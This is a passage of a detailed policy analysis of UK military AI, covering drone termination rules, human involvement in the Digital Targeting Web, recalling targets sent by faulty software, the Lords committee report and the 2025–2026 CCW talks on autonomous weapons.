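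- When a drone only takes pictures for a recogniser on the ground, bringing it down does nothing about a mistaken target that the software has already passed to the artillery.

A termination system also needs a trigger. Software can easily detect that a drone has crossed a boundary or lost its link, but neither trigger would stop a drone that attacks the wrong van while inside its boundary and still connected.

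### Whether the safety rules demand more than the AI rules

JSP 936 requires safe behaviour outside a system's design conditions but leaves the team to decide what that means. The aviation articles are more specific about a lost link, one of the most likely failures, and call for routes, recovery sites and termination protocols. For larger aircraft, they also call for a pilot who can normally step in at once. Departing from the articles generally requires the agreement of a regulator or, in an emergency, of a commander who records the decision.

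Most of what the articles add concerns recovering or ending a flight, often without human help. A team could comply with an aircraft that nobody can interrupt, if the procedures were good enough. The articles add almost nothing for software that chooses targets. For vessels, any stopping requirement depends on maritime regulations, and the government's public statements do not describe what those regulations require.

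The aviation rules may still make an abort function more likely. A drone that a pilot can redirect in flight already has a receiver, a protected link and a trained operator, which are the expensive parts of an abort function. The team might then only need to let the pilot's command override the attack software, and would struggle to argue that the cost of that change is grossly disproportionate to the lives it might save.

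The rules could soon become looser. In February 2026 the MOD opened a call for evidence, since closed, on the regulation of uncrewed and autonomous systems. Its *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026) repeats the aim of an environment "as permissive and simple as possible", while recognising that safety is imperative. In May, the Military Aviation Authority (2026) still had revisions of RA 1600 and RA 2320 outstanding, and it expected its planned work on AI and autonomy to produce advisory guidance instead of regulation. If the revised RA 2320 dropped the expectation that a pilot can intervene immediately, nothing in JSP 936 would replace it.

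## The Digital Targeting Web: human involvement in AI-assisted targeting

The safety rules for drones and boats add almost no requirements for software that helps to choose targets, and the MOD is now investing heavily in such software. Its Digital Targeting Web will link "sensors" that detect threats, "deciders" that assess them and choose a response, and "effectors", such as guns, missiles or electronic jammers, that carry it out. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) says in a briefing that these interconnected systems will support human operators' decisions.

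The government announced £1 billion for the Digital Targeting Web in 2025, and promised a first version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. In January 2026 the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that, in outline, the first version would digitise selected targeting processes, according to Parallel Parliament's *Military Intelligence* (2026). Rear Admiral Stroude, quoted by the London defence trade show DSEI, said it would prioritise software-hosting platforms and links to the RAF's and Royal Navy's own networks. The first version therefore seems likely to move data between people faster rather than choose targets itself.

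POST notes that the Digital Backbone, the shared infrastructure on which the targeting web depends, has run behind schedule. In November 2026, *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), found strong foundations but gaps in carrying out the plan. It recommended testing the connections between systems at realistic scale.

The Army's part of the web is Project Asgard, which Drone Wars UK says uses AI to connect sensors with artillery, tanks, rockets and soldiers. The Army took a prototype to a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025 and plans upgrades beyond 2026. According to Computer Weekly, the MOD has awarded contracts to suppliers including Oracle, BT and Faculty AI through a framework that will be the "primary delivery route" for Asgard.

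### Where a person decides

POST gives a hypothetical example of the web at work, an attack by enemy drones on a British base on an island:

1. A Royal Navy ship's sensor detects the drones. Nobody has to decide anything yet.
2. The ship destroys some of them. POST does not specify who orders this, but it is presumably the ship's crew.
3. Software automatically sends the preliminary identification to a nearby headquarters, again without a human decision.
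4. People at the headquarters confirm the threat and order an RAF jet to shoot down the remaining drones. This is the main decision to attack.
5. Ground forces at the base receive the same information and prepare their air defences.

The jet adds a further safeguard. Its pilot may see that one of the "drones" is a light aircraft and hold fire, and the headquarters can call off the attack by radio.

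In POST's other example, a ground radar detects a suspected tank, and the system alerts a commander that a reconnaissance drone is close enough to check. The drone confirms the tank's position, and the system matches the target to the best nearby weapon. POST does not mention anyone approving an attack, but its account ends before anyone fires, so it does not show that the attack would be automatic.

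*Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) takes a similar case further. It describes a drone that investigates something a satellite has detected and instantly sends the coordinates to an artillery unit, with no human involvement in the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. The paper presents this as something the web could make possible, not as current British practice. Soldiers might still load and fire the gun, but this would add very little human control, because a gunner who receives only a set of coordinates cannot judge whether there is really a tank there.

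### "Automation by default, human by exception"

In March 2026 the MOD's Defence Targeting Enterprise prepared slides about the Digital Targeting Web for an industry day. Tollast and colleagues quote one of its strategic principles as "automation by default, human by exception". Another was that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". The slides also included a goal in the form "XX targets in XX time".

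Slides for suppliers cannot amend the 2022 policy or JSP 936, and a principle stated in a few words does not show how the MOD will authorise any particular strike. But companies tend to build what a customer asks for. A designer who took the phrase literally might produce an interface that lets an attack go ahead unless somebody objects, and the MOD would then have to pay to change it.

The word "automation" can be read more mildly, since in JSP 936 an automated system performs only pre-programmed actions. Most targeting work is collecting, sorting and forwarding information. If the principle means that software should copy coordinates between systems without someone retyping them, it is harmless and probably prevents mistakes. In June 2025 the minister Maria Eagle spoke of "the automation of processes" (Parallel Parliament, *Military Intelligence*, 2025), which fits that reading.

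The MOD's published position is closer to ordinary human approval, though it is poorly drafted. *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026*, which the MOD released on 20 March 2026, the same month as the slides, sets out problems for industry to solve. One of its guiding principles is "Assume automation; prove trust". The book requires that humans "remain in the loop" for AI-assisted decisions, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this means that people assist and the machine decides. The drafters almost certainly meant the reverse, because in the accompanying example the AI makes recommendations and human operators validate them against the rules of engagement. The MOD planned to revise the book every quarter and could easily correct the sentence.

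*Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026), which quotes a *Financial Times* report, records that some officials want human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said there must always be a human in the loop but indicated that machines might make targeting decisions in exceptional circumstances. The slides instead treat human decisions as the exception. The two positions are compatible only if the slides concern data handling and Carns was talking about the decision to attack.

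### What "by exception" could mean in practice

Suppose the web produces 1,000 possible targets a day. The software identifies 950 of them with high confidence and refers the other 50 to an officer. If 1 per cent of the high-confidence identifications are wrong, nine or ten wrong targets a day go forward without anyone looking at them, because the officer sees only the 50 referred cases.

Having people check all 1,000 might be feasible. At two minutes each, the checks would take about 33 hours of work, which five people could finish in nearly seven hours. At 20 minutes each, they would take 333 hours of work and need about 50 people to finish in the same time. The case for involving people only by exception depends heavily on how long a proper check takes, and a check that is too quick may achieve little. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and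 legal integrity* cites an estimate that small army teams could make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. A team of five sharing these equally would have 18 seconds for each decision, though many of the decisions would presumably not be about attacks.

The exceptions could instead depend on the possible harm. The software might refer every target within 500 metres of a home to an officer, regardless of its confidence score, and forward targets in empty country without review. This is a much better rule because officers would review the targets where a mistake would do the most harm. It still requires accurate information about where civilians are, and a map of homes would miss people sheltering elsewhere, such as a family in a barn.

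### Whether the principle complies with British policy

The 2022 policy requires context-appropriate human involvement for weapons that "identify, select and attack targets". Read narrowly, this would exempt the web, which identifies and selects targets but does not attack them. An ordinary howitzer only attacks them. However, if software sends coordinates to a gun that fires on them automatically, the combination does all three, and it would be odd if the MOD could avoid its own rule by treating the software and the gun as separate systems.

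JSP 936 closes most of this gap because it covers digital systems as well as weapons. If the connected system can choose and attack targets to achieve a commander's goal, the directive also classes it as autonomous and requires meaningful human control over it.

The best case for compliance relies on preset limits, which the 2022 policy expressly accepts as a form of human involvement. Before an operation, commanders and ministers decide which targets forces may attack, where, with which weapons and at what risk to civilians. They also approve a list of places that nobody may strike. The Ministry of Defence wants "policy-as-code" in the web, which presumably means writing such rules into the software. The software could then stop a battery from receiving coordinates inside a hospital's grounds. On this view, people have made the important decisions in advance, and "by exception" refers only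 to cases the limits do not settle.

That case is convincing for a ship under missile attack but much weaker for a targeting web that serves a whole army for months. Limits loose enough to cover every kind of target in every kind of terrain would be little better than an unbounded instruction to "attack tanks", and could hardly give people meaningful control over each attack's effects.

There is also a good argument that the principle conflicts with the policy whatever the limits are. Deciding what human involvement suits a context requires looking at the context first, but a default of automation sets the usual answer before anyone has looked. The MOD's 2022 objection to arbitrary early limits on AI applies equally to an early presumption against human involvement, and the policy's own default was human-machine teaming. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* calls the policy's wording "vague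 to the point of meaninglessness", but the wording still requires a team to consider the context.

The MOD could reply that a default can be changed and that its teams will examine each use before adopting it. If they do, the principle complies with JSP 936 for routine work and for a few well-bounded defences. If the MOD applied it to attacks on land near civilians, and people looked only at targets the software flagged as doubtful, it would breach JSP 936 unless the limits were very tight.

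### Steps that would have to stay with a person

The 2022 policy and JSP 936 leave each team to divide the steps of targeting between people and software. Tollast and colleagues offer one firm starting point from existing targeting practice. When an attack risks killing civilians, staff must quantify and reduce the risk, and then an authorised person must accept it. Software could estimate that an attack would probably kill two civilians, but only an authorised person can accept those deaths.

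The table applies that reasoning to the other steps. It is an inference from British policy, not an MOD list.

| Step | Could software do it alone? |
|---|---|
| Collect and combine sensor data | Yes, if people monitor its accuracy |
| Send a drone to look more closely | Usually |
| Judge that an object is a lawful target | Only within tight preset limits |
| Accept the expected risk to civilians | No |
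| Approve the attack | Only within tight preset limits |
| Loosen the limits or remove a place from the no-strike list | No |

The last row matters because the case for preset limits depends on people having set them. If software could enlarge its own search area when it ran out of targets, nobody would have decided that the larger area was acceptable.

Even sending a drone can affect targeting decisions. If software chooses which suspected targets get a second look, it also determines which ones an officer has good evidence about. An officer who sees a clear picture of a tank and a blurred one of a lorry may approve both because the system ranked them equally.

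### What practitioners told RUSI

Tollast and colleagues interviewed officials, service members and people in industry, and found no agreement on how much the web will change. One senior policymaker said targeting policy was "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades. But practitioners often lacked a shared understanding of how their roles would change, including which tasks the MOD would automate. This is a practical problem for human control, because a target may go unchecked if the analysts expect a major to check it and the major thinks they already have.

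Some practitioners also doubted the need for such rigorous legal and ethical safeguards, because enemies who ignore the rules can act faster. The interviews do not show how common this view is, and policy officials told the researchers they wanted to increase speed and capacity "while maintaining quality". But an officer who sees checks as a dangerous delay seems less likely to stop an attack over a small doubt.

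The paper strongly criticises the principle that safeguards must accelerate tempo. It argues that checks are extra steps, and can no more speed up targeting than friction can speed up a moving object. This is true compared with having no check at all, but the principle makes more sense when a new check replaces a slower one. If a clerk needs ten minutes to compare a target with a paper list of protected sites, and software needs two seconds, using the software speeds up the work. The principle becomes dangerous when a check cannot be made faster without being made worse, such as watching a house for an hour to see whether children live there. A team told that safeguards "must" accelerate tempo would be under pressure to drop that check.

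Technology will not remove the need for such judgements. Tollast and colleagues point out that an enemy can transmit false radio and radar signals, so staff will often need a picture from a drone or satellite before they attack, and many units will want those sensors at once. A mobile phone mast may both guide enemy drones and carry civilians' calls. They conclude that humans will therefore have to make many targeting decisions in several stages, which limits how much faster targeting can become.

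They also expect large wars to push decisions down the chain of command, because ministers cannot follow hundreds of strikes a day over unreliable communications. Junior commanders would then approve most attacks on targets that appear unexpectedly, and would need the power to stop those attacks too. A captain who can order a strike in one minute but needs a colonel's permission to cancel it will often get that permission too late.

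Other changes favour speed. According to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, ministers gave the MOD's rapid AI taskforce £100 million and exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls, and the MOD replaced its ethics panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group". These changes do not suspend JSP 936, but they leave fewer people responsible for asking for a delay.

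### Stopping software that gives advice

A targeting system has no engine to cut, so stopping it can mean several different things.

| Act | What it prevents | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a recommendation | One proposed attack | The same mistake in later recommendations |
| Pause a data feed | New targets based on that feed | Attacks on targets already found with it |
| Recall a target already sent | An attack that has not yet happened | Attacks by units the recall does not reach |
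| Revert to manual targeting | Further reliance on the software | Attacks on targets it sent earlier |

Rejecting a recommendation is the easiest way to intervene, as long as somebody sees it. An operator who knows that the system has misidentified a crane as a rocket launcher can press a button to reject the recommendation, and nobody is hurt. Under involvement by exception, however, the operator might never see a high-confidence recommendation and so could not reject it.

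Pausing a feed is useful when a fault affects many targets. If the enemy sets up fake radio transmitters, staff may want the web to ignore that type of signal until they know which transmissions are real. They also need to find every target that the web has already derived from those signals. The Ministry of Defence asks suppliers to keep the source of information traceable when systems combine it, which would make this search possible. Without such a record, a false signal could pass from the British network to an ally's and return looking like independent confirmation.

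Recalling a target is a way for an operator to call off an attack by weapons that other people control. It works while a gun crew is still preparing to fire, but the targeting software cannot stop a shell that is already in the air.

### Why switching off does not recall a target

Suppose an Army headquarters uses the web to find enemy rocket launchers. At 10:00 the software identifies one, an officer approves the attack, and the web sends the coordinates to a British battery, an allied battery and a drone unit. Jamming has cut off the drone unit, so a relay station stores the unit's copy. At 10:04 an analyst sees from a better picture that the "launcher" is a lorry carrying drainpipes. At 10:05 she shuts down the software at headquarters.

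The lorry is still in danger. The British and allied gunners have the coordinates on their own screens and need nothing more from headquarters. At 10:20 the jamming stops, and the relay sends its stored copy to the drone unit, which first learns of the target 15 minutes after the shutdown.

The delayed delivery follows from features the MOD wants. The Challenge Book describes a unit that loses its connection, stores incoming data and "automatically forwards the backlog to headquarters and relevant effectors" when the link returns. It also asks for delivery by several routes and "intelligent retry strategies". These features are valuable when jamming is heavy, but they also make an error harder to recall, because more copies exist and the network keeps trying to deliver them. The book does not ask for a way to recall a target or cancel a stored message, although suppliers could offer one.

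Shutting down first may make things worse, since the web is also the quickest way to send a cancellation. The analyst would do better to stop new targets going out, send a cancellation to everyone who received the old target, and wait for acknowledgements. She could then radio or telephone any unit that had not replied, and shut the software down afterwards if it still seemed faulty. She would need a list of recipients, which the "immutable audit trails" that the MOD wants could supply, provided that staff can read them in seconds.

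A cancellation can also arrive too late or not at all, so each target could carry an expiry time. If the lorry's coordinates had expired at 10:10, they would already have been invalid when the drone unit received them at 10:20. Expiry works without a link, like a timer in a munition. A lorry driving at 40 kilometres per hour covers nearly seven kilometres in ten minutes, so gunners lose little when its old position expires. A bridge's coordinates could remain valid for days, but the people on it keep changing, so somebody would still need to look again before attacking. Expiry also requires every unit's clock to agree, and the MOD already asks suppliers how to maintain a common time across the web.

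The MOD wants to pass British targeting data "direct to allied effector", but a British analyst cannot order an allied battery to hold fire unless the alliance has given her that authority. Tollast and colleagues also warn that an unconnected allied system might mark a target as legitimate when another force has identified it as a risk to civilians. Even if the ally accepted a British cancellation, its own software could then identify the same target again.

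### Recalling the work of a faulty model

One bad target is manageable, but a faulty update could produce hundreds. Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations an hour for three hours before staff notice the fault. Officers have approved 240 of the 300, and forces have attacked 150 of those, leaving 90 waiting. If each takes ten minutes to recheck, one analyst would need 15 hours, and ten would need an hour and a half. The safe course is to suspend all 90 immediately and release each one only after someone has checked it, even though some valid targets will escape.

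Paragraph 91 of JSP 936 requires the unit to take the model out of use, but does not mention the targets the model has already produced. A commander could close the software, claim to have complied, and leave the guns working through the 90 targets. That seems wrong, because forces would still be using the faulty model's output, with the same risk to civilians. The paragraph's general duty to halt deployment when significant harm is imminent is a better basis for suspending the targets. An explicit instruction to recall or recheck a withdrawn system's output would remove the ambiguity.

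The unit must then find targets without the model. Tollast and colleagues note that integrated systems reduce the number of targeting staff that a force needs. If the system fails, the remaining staff have to do work that once occupied many more people. If 60 analysts used to process 300 targets a day and 15 remain, they can process about 75 at the same pace. They will probably be slower if they have never done the work by hand.

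The Challenge Book treats skill fade mainly as a risk that people will forget how to use the web. JSP 936 calls training in reverting to other ways of working essential, and that training is needed for the opposite risk, that people will forget how to work without the web. An exercise could start with the web fully running, introduce a false feed and then remove the software for a day. It would measure how many bad targets the staff recalled, how long each unit took to acknowledge the recall, and how many sound targets the staff could still find with maps, radios and their own eyes.

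## Parliament and the UN talks: calls for firmer rules and the government's replies

Peers, campaigners and other governments have asked Britain for a firmer standard than one that varies with context. The most thorough challenge at home came from a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, set up in January 2023 under Lord Lisvane. The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023, before JSP 936 came out.

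Legal experts and software engineers told the committee that AI could not make sense of the complex context of combat and probably never would, according to Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told*. They expected autonomy to make armed conflict less predictable. They gave this evidence in 2023, and predictions about what AI will never do often turn out to be wrong. Their evidence still helps to explain why the ability to intervene matters, because if a weapon cannot tell a surrendering soldier from one who is reloading, a person who can tell the difference needs a way to stop it.

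The committee accepted that human control is hard to define. In its view, setting a minimum level of it means considering how complex and transparent the system is, how well its operator is trained, and when, where and for how long the system will be used. The committee still wanted human control at every stage. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023) quotes it as calling control over a system's deployment "essential" for human moral agency and for obeying the law. According to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, the committee also wanted the MOD to put the words "ambitious, safe and responsible" into practice and to give Parliament a larger role in decisions on autonomous weapons.

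The government replied in February 2024 in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). The table lists the recommendations relevant to stopping a weapon and the government's reply to each.

| The committee's recommendation | The government's reply |
|---|---|
| Define "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons | Refused |
| Embed human control at all stages, particularly in selecting and attacking targets | Already committed to this, through context-appropriate human involvement |
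| Train operators so that they can override decisions | Agreed, though operators need less technical knowledge than engineers |
| Show Parliament an effective system of weapons reviews, with thresholds for a new review | Described the existing system, but gave no thresholds |
| Agree an international instrument quickly and prohibit weapons that do not comply | Existing humanitarian law is an effective framework, and talks should continue at the UN |
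| Lead efforts to ban AI in nuclear command, control and communications | Committed to human political control of British nuclear weapons instead |

The committee recommended training operators to override decisions, but none of its recommendations on human control was for weapons that an operator can recall or shut down. The government listed controls that apply before, during and after use. The controls during use include targeting procedures, setting a system's parameters and "monitoring performance". If a munition has no receiver, an officer monitoring it may learn of a mistake but cannot prevent it.

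In its reply, the government allows the controls to vary but insists that the requirement of "lawful and ethical effect is immutable". It suggests, for example, that an engagement at sea or a high-speed air defence system might justify more autonomy than a complex urban environment would. But a requirement about effects is hard to check before a weapon is used, whereas an inspector can test a recall link on the ground.

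The reply on weapons reviews has a similar weakness. The committee was worried about weapons that keep learning after deployment, and asked what would trigger a fresh review. The government answered that a new review would be appropriate if an update led to "material changes". A munition whose software changes slightly every week might therefore go a year without one because its team considers no single change material, even if by then it recognises quite different things as targets.

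Peers debated the report on 19 April 2024, according to Parallel Parliament. Computer Weekly reported that some argued for much greater caution, while others wanted less restraint so that Britain could get ahead of its adversaries.

### The argument about a definition

The committee would have called a weapon fully autonomous if, once activated, it could find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without needing further input from an operator. The radar-hunting munition with a preset search area meets that definition, but it is not fully autonomous under the British one because an officer set its limits. With the committee's definition, Parliament would at least have known which weapons need no operator input after activation, and the ability to intervene matters most for those weapons.

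The government had two reasons for refusing. The first was tactical: people in the international debate tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems. The government considered this a threat to British defence interests, especially after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The second was that the definition describes what a system could do at one stage of its life, regardless of the controls people apply at other stages. A ban might then cover a system because it could act autonomously, even if its users always prevented it from doing so, which the government called "an unacceptable constraint".

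The second reason has some force. A ban on every weapon capable of autonomous fire would take away a ship's gun even if the captain never switched on its automatic mode and a sailor controlled every shot. But this is an objection to a ban, and the government could have adopted the committee's definition without one, using it instead to determine which weapons need extra checks.

Britain has since accepted something close to the committee's definition, which it had refused. In September 2026 a UN expert group agreed a working description of lethal autonomous weapons. According to a UN transcript, the chair explained on the last day of the talks that the description depends on what a system "is capable of", not on what it was designed to do. The chair also distinguished between sending a weapon against a particular formation that a person has identified and giving it a class of targets to choose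 from. A weapon given a class of targets still falls within the description, so the munition that looks for a type of radar is covered. Britain welcomed the report that contained this description. The description is provisional and creates no ban, but the same would have been true of the committee's definition.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The committee wanted Britain to lead efforts towards an international prohibition on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The government did not accept a prohibition. It replied that it would maintain human political control of Britain's nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", and was encouraging other nuclear states to promise the same.

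The government's promise would allow software to analyse satellite data and warn of a missile launch, provided that a human political authority decides how to respond. A strict ban might not allow this, because the warning would travel through the nuclear communications system. The promise prevents a machine from ordering a launch, but it offers less protection against a false warning that leaves a prime minister ten minutes to decide.

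The committee and the government may have been closer than their wording suggests. Lisvane told Army Technology, a trade publication, that intelligence gathered with AI might feed into political and military decisions, but he was concerned about the risk of escalation if people handed the decisions themselves to AI. The remaining difference is typical of the whole exchange, since the committee asked for a limit on the technology and the government offered a guarantee about who decides. This guarantee needs less checking than the ordinary standard because it covers only one kind of decision, which very few people can take.

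### Britain's position in the UN talks

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and incendiary weapons. A Group of Governmental Experts does the detailed work in Geneva. The group agrees its text by consensus, so a single state can block it.

The government holds that humanitarian law is an "effective, proven and technology-agnostic framework" which already prohibits using any weapon unlawfully. In its reply to the Lords, it said it would like the experts to write an authoritative statement of how the law applies to these weapons, together with agreed best practice. In March 2023 it co-sponsored draft articles on weapons that nobody could use lawfully and on measures to ensure accountability. Two months later it joined 51 other states in a statement calling for an appropriate level of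 human involvement throughout a weapon's life. The Lords committee would have accepted either a binding treaty or non-binding measures that clarify the law, according to UK Defence Journal's *Government cautioned over use of AI in warfare*.

The main dispute in Geneva is whether a new text should add anything to the law. Varella (2026), a disarmament campaigner, reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that some delegations at the March 2026 session opposed the idea of human control because those words do not appear in humanitarian law. Pakistan replied that states should ask whether the safeguards can meet present challenges. The ICRC wanted "additional specific measures" as well as a restatement of the rules. No treaty rule explicitly requires a weapon to have an abort function, so a text that only restates the law could not require one, although a list of good practice could recommend it.

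Britain has avoided committing itself to negotiations. In September 2025, 42 states, including France, Germany and 12 other NATO members, declared that the group's draft was ready for formal negotiations. Britain did not join them. *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the campaign group Article 36, contrasted this silence with Keir Starmer's speech to the UN a year earlier, in which he warned that armed forces were deploying AI "without agreed rules" and promised that Britain would lead again. Article 36 also accused Britain of leading a joint statement in New York in May 2025 that praised the Geneva forum in order to stop states discussing the subject elsewhere.

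Two months after the call for negotiations, the United Kingdom's *Working paper* (2025) called the draft the "best opportunity" for the group to fulfil its mandate, but proposed using it as the basis for "further discussions and deliberations", a phrase that stops short of negotiation. It identified the description of the weapons and the application of humanitarian law as key issues, and did not mention deactivation.

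Britain has a better case for favouring the Geneva talks than Article 36 acknowledges. Russia takes part in them and would probably stay out of a treaty that other states wrote without it. The government told the Lords that adversaries will use legal instruments to constrain others while pursuing unsafe systems themselves. A rule that Russia had accepted would at least reduce that worry, but Russia can also block such a rule.

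Ministers have been no more specific in Parliament. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Stuart Anderson asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The Foreign Office minister Uma Kumaran cited a UN resolution Britain had co-sponsored, work with NATO and "practical risk-reduction measures" in her answer, recorded in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026). She did not mention override or shutdown, or the Geneva conference due to open four weeks later.

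### Deactivation in the draft text

The draft that Britain praised went through many versions, and the one of 18 December 2025 contains the most direct wording on stopping. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states "should" ensure human judgement and control through several measures, including these:

- Limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself.
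- A bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- A guarantee that the weapon "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

NATO's principle and the US-led Declaration both deal with deactivation when a system shows unintended behaviour. The Geneva deactivation clause does not have this condition, so it could also cover deactivating a weapon that is working properly, for example if a bus pulls up beside its target.

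But "and/or" weakens the clause in the same way that "or" weakens the British policy of 2022. The radar-hunting munition would comply without a receiver, because crashing on open ground when its 30 minutes run out counts as a self-destruction mechanism. The refugees who stop beside the radar after ten minutes would be no safer. Britain could have accepted the clause without changing any requirement in JSP 936. The draft also shares the phrase "context-appropriate" with the British policy, but applies it to "human judgement and control" rather than "human involvement".

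Britain does not appear to have commented publicly on the clause, and it is unclear whether the wording survived. Like the December draft, the July 2026 version set out specific measures for human control, and the ICRC urged states to keep that detail in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Some had already been removed, including a rule that would have restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. In September, after the final session, Austria complained that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

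The ICRC most wanted to add two provisions, both about targets. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence. The other would restore the restriction to targets that are military by nature, because a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying schoolchildren by the time the weapon arrives. Neither would require a recall link. The ICRC therefore shares the MOD's view that limits set in advance can do a great deal to protect civilians, but it wants particular limits to bind everyone, whereas the MOD lets each team choose its own.

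Varella reports that in March 2026 the United States proposed replacing the word "control" with "good faith human judgement and care", and many delegations objected. Britain's rules require meaningful human control, so the American phrase would have been weaker than JSP 936. References to control remained in the text on the last day, but Turkey stated for the record that they should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. The MOD has held the same view since 2022.

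### The November 2026 review conference

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at 128. In the report, the experts asked the CCW's review conference, which meets in Geneva every few years, to endorse the agreed elements and decide what the group should do next.

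States were still far apart at the preparatory meeting the following week. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate, and argued that another round of deliberation would solve nothing. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion and each state to choose its own methods of control. Britain "warmly" welcomed the report, and called for a new mandate that would build on it and "command broad support". That could have meant either negotiation or more discussion, but the emphasis on broad support suggested discussion, since Russia's support was in doubt.

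The conference ran from 16 to 20 November. On its first day, Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the United States was expected to oppose negotiations on a binding treaty. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had called for a binding treaty that would prohibit systems people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia.

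The dozen got what they wanted on the main point. States agreed to hold more talks, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the agreement as watered down after opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding. Overton (2026) writes in *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, that 13 years of talks had produced no binding rules.

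The outcome is compatible with everything Britain asked for in September. It is unclear whether British diplomats argued for anything stronger during the week. No UN text requires Britain to ensure its weapons can be stopped, and none is likely to for several years. Any such duty before then would have to come from the MOD or Parliament.

### Whether anyone can check a flexible standard

The campaign group Drone Wars UK thinks the wording of the British standard is too vague to mean anything. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, adds that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards raise concerns about human control. Vague wording or secrecy might be tolerable alone, but together they leave members of Parliament with no way to tell whether the MOD has made a decision carefully.

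For example, one team might decide that preset limits are enough for the radar-hunting munition, and another that it needs a receiver. Both could cite purpose, environment, threat and risk, which are among the factors the government gave the Lords, and both could have complied with JSP 936. Unless something went wrong, nobody outside the MOD would learn that they had disagreed.

The MOD answers that a fixed technical requirement would be worse because it would go out of date and could forbid lawful weapons that protect people. Requiring every autonomous weapon to obey a recall order until impact would ban a ship's interceptor that flies for five seconds, and there is no good reason to leave the crew undefended for such a rule. The government also told the Lords that, besides flexibility, it relies on legal reviews, safety rules, rules of engagement and the chain of command, all of which predate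 AI.

These are good arguments against a rigid rule but a weaker defence of having no rule, because the existing layers do not settle whether a given weapon should be recallable. The committee had also found that transparency and challenge were not yet central to the MOD's approach, and the government conceded that it had "more to do". It promised to publish the ethics panel's minutes and did so, but it has since replaced the panel.

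### A duty with stated exceptions

A duty that applies by default and lists its exceptions might meet both concerns. The December 2025 draft would impose such a duty if "and/or" were changed to "or, where that is not feasible,". A weapon would then need a way for someone to deactivate it in time, and could rely on a self-destruct timer only if the team showed that such deactivation was not feasible. The British aviation rules on intervening in the flight of larger drones already take this form.

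An MOD version might require that people be able to call off an attack by any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets, unless there is too little time for a person to act or a communications link would make the weapon useless. A named official would have to accept each exception in writing, state which preset limits replace the link, and review the exception after two years. The scope comes from the 2022 policy, so the MOD could adopt the duty without the definition it refused to give the Lords.

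| Case | Result under such a duty |
|---|---|
| Ship's interceptor, five seconds in flight | Exempt after launch, but the crew must be able to order the system to hold fire |
| Radar-hunting munition, 30-minute search | Needs a receiver, unless an official accepts that jamming makes one useless |
| Loitering munition over farmland with civilian traffic | Needs an abort link |
| Target that software sends automatically to a gun | Someone must be able to recall it until the gun fires |

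The rule would not date quickly, because it describes what a person must be able to do rather than the equipment. It would also allow the ship's defences. The munition is the hardest case. Enemies jam radio links in most modern wars, so every team could claim the exception for jamming, and the rule might then rarely apply. The MOD could guard against this by requiring evidence from trials and by refusing the exception for long searches over populated land. If a link would let an operator save the refugees even half the time, the team should have to explain why that does not justify fitting a receiver.

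Secrecy is a more serious objection. An enemy that knew which British munitions carry no receiver would know which ones it cannot jam or deceive with false orders. But the MOD could give totals instead of publishing a list. If the rule covered 20 types of weapon, the MOD could tell a select committee that operators can recall 12 of them, that 5 act too quickly to be recalled and that 3 are exempt because of jamming. Members could then ask about those three in a closed session. The Lords committee pointed out that there are established ways to give Parliament sensitive information, and the government replied that it had already provided closed briefings.

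Other states might cite a British duty as the starting point for a treaty, and the government would probably also object to the duty for that reason. But a duty with exceptions for fast defensive weapons would be a far better starting point for Britain than an outright ban, and it would give British diplomats something specific to propose when the talks resume.

A recall link would not give campaigners everything they want, because it does not prohibit weapons that target people, a ban Article 36 considers critical. The MOD would still enforce its own rule and could repeal it without asking Parliament, unless ministers gave enforcement to a regulator or put the duty into law. But a select committee that knew three munitions were exempt could ask who had signed the exemptions, and the MOD would have to be able to tell them.
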